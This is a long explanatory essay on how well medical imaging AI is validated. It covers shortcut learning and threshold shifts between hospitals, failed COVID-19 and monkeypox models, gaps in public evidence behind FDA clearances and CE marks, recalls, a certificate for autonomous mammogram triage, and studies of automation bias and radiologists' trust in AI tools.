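A model can learn genuine signs of disease and still do worse elsewhere, because those signs look different on another machine or in another population. The Mount Sinai patients were 63 on average, and most had portable X-rays in bed because they were too unstable to go to the radiology department. The Indiana patients averaged 50 and were all outpatients. Older lungs, poorer positioning and other illnesses all change how an X-ray looks. If a paper reports neither the age of its patients nor the make of its scanners, a hospital cannot judge whether its own patients and scanners are similar.

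Sometimes the model still ranks patients correctly, but its scores have shifted. Suppose healthy patients' scores form a bell curve centred on 0 and diseased patients' scores one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the developers set the threshold at 1. A new scanner then produces slightly brighter images, which raises every score by 0.5.

| | First hospital | Second hospital, same threshold |
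|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% |
| Specificity | 84% | 69% |
| False alarms per 100 healthy patients | 16 | 31 |

Everyone's score moved by the same amount, so the AUC is unchanged, but false alarms almost double. The neck-fracture software that lost specificity but not sensitivity on older patients may have had a similar shift in scores, along with a real decline in its ability to distinguish patients with fractures from those without.

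The second hospital can fix this by choosing a new threshold, but it needs its own labelled patients to do so. Some papers reset the threshold in this way without making the consequence clear. Zech and colleagues state that they reset it on each test set to reach 95% sensitivity. For the model trained on both hospitals, that gave a specificity of 71% internally and 23% in Indiana. A hospital using the original threshold would have got a different sensitivity and specificity, which the study does not report. The calibration results suggest that the original threshold would have transferred poorly. A well-calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1, and in these tests the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. Both extremes came from applying a model from one of the two large hospitals to the other, where the pneumonia rate differed nearly thirtyfold.

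Careful researchers state the threshold, identify the data they used to choose it, and report external sensitivity and specificity at that same value. If they report external results at an "optimal" threshold, they probably chose it after seeing those results.

### COVID-19 as a full case

In 2020 these faults appeared together in hundreds of papers on COVID-19. A team led by the University of Cambridge, with Michael Roberts as first author, reviewed models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies from 1 January to 3 October 2020. Initial screening left 415, and a quality check left 62. The team judged that none of the models in those 62 studies was of potential clinical use.

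According to the university's summary, many training sets were too small, and many studies did not say where their images came from. Some teams trained and tested on the same data. Others used what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", public collections merged and renamed until nobody could trace their contents. Several studies took their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from children. Roberts said that because children were far less likely to have the disease, such a model could at best tell children from adults. Radiologists and other clinicians often had no part in the work.

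Most of the manuscripts had not been peer reviewed. The university's summary does not report faults separately for reviewed and unreviewed papers, so it does not show whether the reviewed ones were better. Other evidence suggests that review did little to keep poor data out. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* (Vega, Schneider and Satagopam, 2023) cites a review by Garcia and colleagues of more than a hundred COVID-19 X-ray datasets. Only nine contained enough information to assess bias properly, and the most popular datasets, which over two hundred peer-reviewed articles had used, were not among them.

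Born and colleagues were less severe than the Cambridge team, but the two verdicts are compatible, because a paper can be well ahead of its field and still fall short of what a clinic needs. Born and colleagues also found that almost 70% of papers relied on public databases, which usually held a few hundred patients at most and little detail about them.

Review articles did little to help readers tell good studies from bad ones. Jemioło, Storman and Orzechowski (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Detection in Medical Imaging*, graded 22 reviews of these studies with a standard quality tool, and all received the lowest rating, "critically low". Twelve did not mention any earlier review. On average, the reviews covered only 14% of the relevant studies available at the time.

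Few of the models reached patients. Gensheimer (2026), in *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, counts over 1,000 papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and knows of none whose model went into clinical use. He points out that nasal swabs were quick and quite accurate, so there was little need for an X-ray test. CT has at least one exception. Born and colleagues list a system that 16 hospitals installed within four weeks, though that does not show it helped anyone.

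Some studies have continued to rely on internal tests since the COVID-19 emergency. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images*, a 2025 paper, reports more than 98% sensitivity for a model built on data from 87,231 patients in 19 countries, and presents this as better than the standard laboratory test for some new variants. The figure comes from cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the same dataset and is therefore an internal test even when the images come from many countries. A large dataset does not help if the sick and healthy patients came from different places, as Zech and colleagues showed with more than 150,000 X-rays.

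### Monkeypox and the covered rash

When monkeypox spread in 2022, a group of graduate students and their colleagues posted two preprints, one with a dataset and one with a model. They had collected 161 pictures through Google, labelled as monkeypox (43), chickenpox (47), measles (17) and normal skin (54). Some were watermarked photographs from commercial picture agencies. The paper says that doctors checked the data and the model's performance but does not explain how. It reported 97% accuracy in telling monkeypox from chickenpox and 88% in telling monkeypox from everything else. It did not say whether the team had split the images into training and test sets before augmenting them. The students wrote that they were inspired by the COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues had tested. By the time the students wrote this, the collection's creator had added a warning against claiming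 diagnostic performance without a clinical study.

As a check, Vega and colleagues covered the blisters and rashes with rectangles and trained the same type of network on what was left of the images.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy with the rash covered |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeypox or chickenpox | 97% | 94% |
| Monkeypox or anything else | 88% | 91% |

A model that does as well without the rash must be using something else, perhaps the background, the lighting or the part of the body in view. The rectangles may also have helped it, because their number and position follow the lesions. Even so, the original accuracy is not evidence that the model had learned to recognize the disease.

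Peer review failed here as it did with the autism photographs. The check needed no new patients, and any referee could have asked for it. Vega and colleagues list eight later papers that cited the students' work, six of them peer-reviewed. Two appeared in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, which also published the criticism. The students said they had done the work as part of their training, and Vega and colleagues put much of the blame on supervisors, referees and editors.

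### Is it enough for a model to work in one hospital?

A hospital could argue that it only needs a model to work on its own scanners and patients. If a model trained on them gives good results there, a poor score in Indiana does not matter to the hospital. On this view, even a shortcut might be acceptable as long as it keeps working.

A tool made for one site can suit its equipment and mix of patients better than a general product, and external validation is a poor test of a tool that will be used only there. But conditions also vary within a hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in more than 6,000 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they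 looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could improve its accuracy by recognising the department. It would then underestimate pneumonia in the emergency department, and its scores would change when the hospital replaced a machine.

Accuracy can also fall over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The model scored an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients from the first set, which covered the year to February 2021. On the second set, which overlapped with the first but ran to January 2022, the AUC fell to 0.67.

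A local test would therefore have to use patients who arrived after the training images were collected, and include everyone for whom the hospital would use the tool. The hospital would have to fix the threshold beforehand. It would also need separate results for each department and type of scanner, because a model can score well overall by recognising which ward an image came from. For a treatable condition, the hospital should check the model on patients who have not yet been treated, to make sure it isn't detecting tubes and drains instead of the condition.

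Such a test takes many patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 people with the disease. Finding them would take about 400 X-rays at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate and nearly 14,000 at Indiana's. For a rare disease, one hospital may wait years to collect enough cases, and its scanners and patients may have changed by then. The hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals, which requires a model that works in more than one of them.

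## Does clearance by a regulator supply the missing evidence?

A hospital that can't test a model on hundreds of its own patients can't rely on regulatory clearance to fill the gap. Companies do send regulators data that no journal referee sees. But in the United States most AI devices only have to match a device already on sale, and in Europe the clinical evidence stays confidential. A buyer therefore can't tell from clearance alone whether the evidence for a product has been published or how thoroughly the product was validated. One cleared product may have been tested in a randomised trial and another only on a few hundred stored scans.

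### Three routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its requirements on a device's risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must show safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. A device of low to moderate risk goes through the De Novo route if no comparable device is on the market. If there is one, the company can file a 510(k).

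In a 510(k), a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. FDA's database page, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, defines this as being as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the standard is comparative and that a submission includes clinical data only "as appropriate". A company can therefore get an image reader cleared with a test on stored scans, without showing that patients do better when doctors use it.

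Nearly all medical AI takes the 510(k) route. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the 691 devices on the FDA's AI list in July 2023 and found that 668 had come through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through PMA. They warn that a predicate may have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so small risks can build up over generations of devices. If the FDA accepted a shortfall of two percentage points in sensitivity as equivalent, the fifth successor to a product with 90% sensitivity could have a sensitivity of 80%, even though each device had passed its comparison with the one before.

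The FDA can break such chains of predicates. Since 1976 it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 84% of them since 2012, and it can move a type of device into the high-risk class. It also points out that the average 510(k) submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages, and that excessive demands would delay useful devices. That argument is reasonable for software that measures the volume of an organ, but weaker for software that sets the order in which a doctor reads scans.

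### The count of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for public evidence behind every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, including 1,059 in radiology (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, August 2026).

| | All devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
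| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the radiology devices (0.3%) had a registered trial, compared with 9.5% of the cardiovascular ones. Of the 34 trials, 25 had fewer than 500 participants, including nine with fewer than 100. The main outcome in 28 trials was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. The paper's abstract describes all 34 as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

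To link trials to devices, the team used a program to scan the FDA's online 510(k) summaries for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. They then searched PubMed for articles that carried those numbers. This method misses a trial if the summary omits its number, and a publication if its PubMed record omits the number. It also misses unregistered studies, which include most retrospective tests of accuracy, and trials that start after clearance, which can't appear in the summary written for that clearance.

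MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, is an example of this effect. It tested Transpara, an FDA-cleared program, and is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov. But it is almost certainly not among the 34, because the team recorded no trial that ran only in one country outside the United States (the location of one trial was unknown).

The 12 publications are therefore only those that a reader can find by following registration numbers from the FDA's summaries. The figure is far too low as a count of published studies, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't search systematically for unregistered ones. The figure of three devices with patient-centred outcomes is more reliable, because the team also ran an automated PubMed search for device names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". However, it covers only trials whose main outcome was patient-centred,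 so a trial that measured survival as a secondary outcome would not count.

The study doesn't compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, so it can't show that AI gets easier treatment than other technology. Few people would demand a mortality trial for a new model of X-ray machine, for example.

### Why another study found publications for 39.4%

Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the 691 devices they studied (39.4%). They searched MEDLINE and Web of Science for journal articles, using the names of devices, manufacturers and institutions, with up to three searches per device. They counted any article that analysed the device's performance, with or without a registered trial. The 39.4% is therefore not the share of FDA summaries that contain published data.

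A third study, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023, nearly the same set that Lin and colleagues covered. It used a stricter rule, counting only approvals that included a link to a scientific publication with safety and efficacy data.

| Study | Devices | How it found publications | Share with a publication |
|---|---|---|---|
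| *A scoping review of reporting gaps* | 692 | Link in the FDA approval | 1.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Search by device, maker and institution | 39.4% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Trial numbers in FDA summaries, then PubMed | 0.9% |

The first two rows differ about twentyfold on almost the same devices, so the method explains most of the gap. The third study's later date explains little, because even if none of the 666 devices added since July 2023 had an article, the 272 with articles would still be 20% of 1,357.

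Counting registered trials also understates prospective testing. Among the 691 devices, 53 summaries (7.7%) cited at least some prospectively collected data, and six reported a randomised trial. The larger and later study found only 30 prospective trials. Some companies evidently either did not register their prospective studies or left the registration number out of the summary.

Both counts found three devices with data on patient outcomes, though not necessarily the same three. Lin and colleagues reached theirs by reading the summaries themselves. A hospital can reasonably expect to find some article about a well-known product, but not one that reports whether patients lived longer or had fewer complications.

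### What the public summaries leave out

The summaries are supposed to set out the evidence behind the FDA's decision. Of the 691 that Lin and colleagues read, 46.7% gave no study design and 81.6% did not say how many sites had supplied data. Among those that gave numbers, the median sample size was 300 and the median number of sites was four, but sample sizes ranged from five to 374,160. Only 24.0% of summaries reported sensitivity, 22.0% specificity and 6.2% positive predictive value. Just 31 described the patients' demographics.

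Some of these gaps are harmless, because the list includes whole scanners that use AI to sharpen images and have no diagnostic sensitivity to report. But a hospital that wants to know whether a fracture detector was tested on patients of similar age to its own, at a threshold fixed in advance, usually can't find out from the FDA's website.

Reporting has improved in some respects. Among devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 52.4% of summaries specified whether the data were retrospective or prospective, up from 39.4% before. The share of devices with a peer-reviewed article fell from 43.7% to 31.9%, but there had been less time to publish one on the newer devices.

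### What recalls can and can't reveal

Recalls might expose weak products that clearance let through. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. About 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, and roughly another 3% over the next two years combined.

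Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after allowing for manufacturer type, year and specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The team suggests that investor pressure for quick launches may explain the second figure, but it didn't test this.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the first link look weaker. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, and 43 of them had a recall.

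| Clinical performance study | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rates differ threefold. However, the strongest predictor of recall in the study was whether the AI came built into hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of those combined devices and 2.1% of the standalone programs. After adjustment for hardware and other characteristics, the estimated recall rate for devices with missing information was 1.39 times that of devices with a reported study. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under the model, was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no link. For a typical radiology device, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one.

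A reported study may also lack details of its design. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier study of the same 903 devices, found that of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four had details of the study's design.

Recalls are a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy. The reasons in Lin and colleagues' list include a probe handle that could crack, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, and images that could appear flipped. Low sensitivity is the example reason given for only one of the 40 recalled devices. If a hospital's new scanner causes a model to miss more cancers, this will rarely prompt a recall, because the missed cancers come to light months later, one patient at a time, and nobody may connect them with the software.

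### What the FDA knows and the public doesn't

The FDA bases its decisions on the full submission, not on the short public summary. Manufacturers must also report serious problems after a device goes on sale. In AuntMinnie's report on the 1,357 devices, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, members of the research team said the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep." A company may have run a good external test and kept it private.

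That is a fair point, but hospitals would have to trust evidence they can't see. The team lists the FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, among the non-public mechanisms, although anyone can search it online, as Lin and colleagues did. They found 489 reports on 36 of the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They doubt these numbers are complete, since users often don't report problems and may not recognise a wrong diagnosis as a device problem. For example, if the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, there is no visible malfunction to report.

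Software raises another difficulty, because developers want to keep improving it. A company normally has to make a new submission before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can agree certain changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A company could use one to retrain a model on images from new scanners, which would address some of the loss of accuracy over time. How demanding a plan is depends on its tests, and a company could meet its terms with previously collected scans.

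In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on submissions for AI software. It recommends that companies describe their data, report performance for subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor the product after sale. It also encourages them to put more of this information in the public summary. Such guidance isn't binding. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, current FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them. They want a staged series of studies ending in trials of patient outcomes after clearance.

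### CE marks and the evidence behind them

In Europe, a device needs a CE mark, which shows that it complies with European law. For most diagnostic software, the company must get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires clinical evidence for each product and monitoring after sale, but companies don't have to publish either, so journal articles are often the only evidence that a hospital can read.

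Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed articles on 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. An update by several of the same researchers, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), also titled *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, covered 173 products and literature up to March 2023. Of these products, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed article.

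Most of those articles were about accuracy. The team sorted them into six levels, from technical feasibility (level 1) and accuracy of the software alone (level 2), through effects on doctors' diagnoses (level 3), treatment decisions and patients' health, to costs and benefits for society (level 6). The share of products with at least one article at level 3 or above rose from 18% to 31%. An ordinary reader study counts as level 3, so reaching that level does not mean a product had been shown to help patients. Among the newer articles, 41% used data from several centres, up from 30%. Only 16% were prospective and 45% were independent of the vendor, both slightly lower than before, though these falls could be due to chance.

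Some of the increase reflects time on the market. Of the 85 products in both reviews, 39% had an article in 2020 and 81% in 2023. These figures leave out 13 products that had been discontinued or had left the register, and products that fail may well have had less research behind them. A hospital that buys a product in its first year on the market can expect to find much less published research than these percentages suggest.

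The update also shows that searches by name can miss many articles. PubMed searches for vendors and products found 274 of the 421 new articles. The other 147, more than a third, came from a register of AI products and the vendors' websites. Lin and colleagues relied on name searches alone, so their 39.4% may be too low as well.

Official European records have not supplied the missing evidence. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 radiology products in class IIb, the second-highest of the MDR's four risk classes. It found no entry in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, for products from Siemens Healthineers, Annalise.AI or Delft Imaging Systems.

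### A certificate for reading mammograms without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a class IIb certificate under the MDR for what it calls autonomous triage. According to its press release (Vara, 2026), in organised breast screening its software can now report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the other examinations. The company describes this as the first such certificate for breast AI anywhere. These details come from the company, not from the certificate itself, and the release doesn't name the notified body.

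In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own from photographs of the retina (The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, 2026). Vara had announced an earlier CE certificate in October 2025, for software that acts as an independent second reader.

Vara cites the PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, as important evidence for the new certificate. PRAIM followed more than 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the software and 5.7 per 1,000 when they didn't, and they called slightly fewer women back for further tests. But The Next Web points out that the study tested AI-supported double reading, in which radiologists still read the mammograms. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, so women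 were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

PRAIM can show whether radiologists find more cancers with the software than without it, but the safety of autonomous triage depends on how many cancers are among the mammograms that nobody reads. PRAIM gives some information about that, since radiologists could still catch a cancer in an examination that the software had marked as normal. But if they looked less carefully because of the mark, they would have missed some of those cancers too. The notified body may have seen a direct test of the autonomous mode, but Vara didn't mention one in its announcement.

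Vara gives much of the credit for the certificate to its monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks changes in mammography equipment and daily performance. If the figures move outside set limits, the system returns a site to full reading by radiologists. According to the company, this provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. The Act treats AI in medical devices under the MDR as high-risk, but a postponement in 2026 moved the start of the duties for this category, including human oversight, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the MDR's own rules on clinical evidence and monitoring govern companies like Vara.

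Monitoring can quickly detect a faulty machine or a sudden shift in the model's scores, but missed cancers are much harder to detect. If radiologists would find 600 cancers among 100,000 women and the software wrongly clears 12 of those cases, the total would fall to 588, but chance alone commonly moves a count of this size by about 24 in either direction. This 2% loss would stand out, at twice the usual chance variation, only after about 10,000 cancers, or some 1.7 million screenings.

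## How do untested claims affect clinical trust?

Radiologists rarely see the files that companies send to regulators, and few have time to read the study behind every program they use. They still have to decide, case by case, how much weight to give the output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias, in which a doctor relies too much on automated advice and accepts wrong output from a weak model, and algorithmic aversion, in which a doctor dismisses correct output from a sound model.

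Hospital staff are more likely to trust weak models or reject sound ones when both come with the same claims. Suppose ten companies offer a hospital software for the same task and all say it is clinically useful, but only three of the programs would work well there. If staff can't tell which three, they can rely on all ten, including the seven weak ones, or rely on none and miss out on the three good ones. The claim helps them only if developers with good evidence make it more often than developers without.

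Experiments clearly show that doctors follow wrong advice, but there is much less evidence that a paper's wording or preprint status causes them to do so.

### Claims of usefulness in 177 studies

Jiayu Feng's October 2026 preprint *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, the audit of models that combine several kinds of data, also compares each paper's claims with the evidence behind them. It covers 177 studies, 81 from an earlier systematic review and 96 randomly sampled from newer PubMed records. The figures for the newer group are estimates, weighted to represent all 926 records in the search. Most of the models used imaging (88.9% of the older studies and an estimated 85.4% of the newer ones), but fewer than half of the studies concerned diagnosis or detection. Most of the others predicted how a disease would progress or respond to treatment.

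Feng recorded the strongest explicit claim in each paper's abstract or conclusion and placed it at one of three levels.

| Strongest claim | Older studies | Newer studies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance only | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Potential clinical usefulness | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Improved care or patient outcomes | 3.7% | 13.7% |

Among the older studies, 84.0% claimed clinical usefulness or better care, as did an estimated 87.7% of the newer ones. None had evaluated its model prospectively.

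These percentages are not rates of false claims, because the broad middle level includes statements that a model "may" or "could" support decisions, which can be true of a model that nobody has tested on new patients. The coding also took judgement. A second reviewer recoded a sample of 36 studies without seeing Feng's codes, and the two agreed on the level of the claim 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

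Among the 81 older studies, claims of usefulness or better care were about as common without supporting evidence as with it. Seventy-three of the studies had neither a prospective evaluation nor any analysis of whether acting on the model's output would do more good than harm. Sixty-one of those 73 (84%) made such a claim, as did seven of the other eight (88%). The claim therefore doesn't help a reader judge whether a study has this evidence.

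An estimated 32.2% of studies that tested a model with decision-curve analysis, which uses existing data to calculate net benefit at different thresholds, said that the model would improve care, compared with 6.5% of other studies. Authors seem to read a favourable curve as proof of benefit, although nobody had yet used the model on a patient. The apparent rise in such claims, from 3.7% to 13.7%, is less certain because it lost statistical significance when Feng added studies from a second database.

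Preprints can't explain any of this, since only two of the 177 studies were preprints. Referees had let nearly all of these claims through. Nagendran and colleagues had seen the same habit in studies comparing AI with clinicians, and they warned that overpromising language could mislead the media and the public, according to Ridley, in *Could imaging AI research be endangering patients?*

### Doctors who get wrong advice

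The best-known experiment on automation bias in imaging is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would find the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

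| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Points lost for each 10-point rise in the system's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 6.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 5.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 3.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. If a system errs in a share *e* of cases, and readers are right in a share *R* of cases with good advice and *W* with bad advice, their overall accuracy is

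(1 − *e*)*R* + *eW*,

which falls by *R* − *W* for each unit of *e*. Take a model that is wrong in 10% of cases at the hospital where its developers built it and in 20% at a new one. Inexperienced readers would drop from 73.7% to 67.7%, and very experienced ones from 78.6% to 74.9%. On these figures, doctors would inherit between a third and three-fifths of any loss of accuracy that the developers never measured.

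That calculation assumes that readers trust the system equally at both hospitals, but real users may notice its mistakes and trust it less. The experiment also had an error rate of 30% after the opening cases, and its readers knew that their answers would not affect any patient.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of brain arteries twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) and once without it. In ten of the scans, the software had mistakenly marked at least one normal vessel.

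Readers' experience mattered even more than in the mammography study. Without the software, the three least experienced readers rated 19 of the 30 sites it had falsely marked as certainly normal. With it, they rated 7 that way and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these harmless findings, up from 9. The three moderately experienced readers gave 18 "certainly normal" ratings without the software and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three neuroradiologists gave 19 in both cases.

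The same deference also helped the beginners, whose sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with the software. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but that drop could be chance in so small a sample. Kim and colleagues designed the study around false alarms, so it doesn't show what radiologists do when the software misses an aneurysm. The readers' comments give some cause for concern, because many assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

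Software can also change how sure a doctor feels without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their BI-RADS category and changed only their confidence in it. They mostly said this was because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

AI can make radiologists more confident without making them more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that four of five radiologists felt more confident reading chest X-rays with AI, but overall accuracy did not improve. For lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, several pairings of radiologist and program did worse than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives.

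### Sound tools that doctors ignore

Some results from these experiments suggest what is lost by rejecting a good program, though the experiments weren't designed to measure this. Beginners in the aneurysm study missed 31% of the aneurysms when reading alone and none with the software. If a department had banned the software after hearing about automation bias, its beginners would have kept missing those aneurysms.

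*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found a similar pattern in several of the 13 studies that reported results for individual readers. In one study of lung nodules, doctors with less than five years' experience reached roughly the sensitivity of those with ten or more once they had AI support. Many of the experience groups in the review contained a single reader, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, the doctors who gain most from a sound model are also those a weak model misleads most. General advice to trust AI more or less can't help them, because they need to know how well the particular program performs on their own patients.

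Low trust in AI is also hard to interpret, because it could be aversion or a fair judgement of a mediocre product. Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI. Their average confidence in using it as a companion reader was 5.4 out of 10, and 12 of them thought it performed worse than a human. The survey did not compare their opinions with the program's accuracy on the mammograms they had read, so we cannot tell whether their low trust was justified.

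### What radiologists say they need

Radiologists say they want strong evidence for AI tools. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022), in *AI in breast screening mammography*, surveyed 87 accredited readers in Britain's breast screening service in 2020. Most called three kinds of evidence essential: national guidelines (77%), studies on nationally representative data (65%) and independent prospective studies (60%). Fewer (43%) said the same of local data. They placed limited value on evidence from vendors.

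Goh and colleagues adapted the same questionnaire for Singapore. Average confidence was 9.3 out of 10 for software tested on local data, 8.8 for use in line with national guidelines and 5.8 for a vendor's own analyses. Opinions varied most on vendor analyses (a standard deviation of 3.2, against 1.0 for local tests), so some of these doctors had fairly high confidence in them. Radiologists quoted in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted scientific validation, assessment by an independent body and the chance to try the software themselves on thousands of mammograms. One worried that the independent body might be corrupt.

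Neither questionnaire is strong evidence about how publication status affects trust. The British one offered a choice of six kinds of evidence, which did not include peer review. The closest evidence is from *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. Eleven said peer-reviewed evidence affected their trust. Sixteen named the institution behind the tool, usually preferring universities and hospitals to companies, and ten mentioned colleagues' opinions. If those answers reflect behaviour, radiologists could trust a preprint from a famous hospital more than a journal article from an unknown firm.

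All these samples are small and probably lean towards people interested in the subject. The British survey reached about a tenth of the country's screening readers. Respondents may also state stricter standards than they apply. In the British survey, 63% took a positive view of AI in screening, although most of the evidence then available came from studies with vendor involvement. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the readers may not have known how weak this evidence was, though several made their support conditional on further testing.

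A real figure can also give doctors reassurance it doesn't support. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a doctor who had attended a briefing on the software's high sensitivity felt reassured that a patient it reported as normal was most likely normal. That is probably true, but it may be mostly because few patients have the disease. If 1% of patients have it, 99% of "normal" reports would be right even if the software chose its answers at random.

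Trying the software oneself is a weaker check than it seems. A program that errs in one case in five has a 33% chance of getting five cases in a row right (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of getting ten. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct examples beforehand to build trust, and Dratsch and colleagues used ten, about as many as a doctor might see in a vendor's demonstration. Even the Serbian radiologists' thousands of mammograms would include few cancers, around a dozen in every 2,000 at the rate of about six per 1,000 women in the German screening study that Vara cites.

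### A "peer-review study" of First Read

An announcement can hide the difference between a preliminary result and a tested one without being false. On 30 November 2026 Aidoc, a company that sells AI to hospitals, released results for First Read, software that drafts radiology reports from images. The announcement, carried in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), describes a "preliminary blinded peer-review study" of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. The trade magazine's summary line shortens this to "20,000 peer-reviewed cases".

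In radiology, "peer-reviewed" can mean that radiologists have checked samples of each other's work for quality control, though most readers would take it to mean that a journal's referees had examined the study. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) explains that the American College of Radiology runs a programme for these checks called RADPEER. Reviewers give a report 1 for agreement, 2 for an understandable miss and 3 for an unacceptable one, and add a letter to show whether the miss is likely to matter clinically (*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, 2025).

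In Aidoc's study, specialist radiologists graded reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with First Read. "Peer review" here refers to this grading, not to review by a journal. No journal article or preprint describing the study appears to be public.

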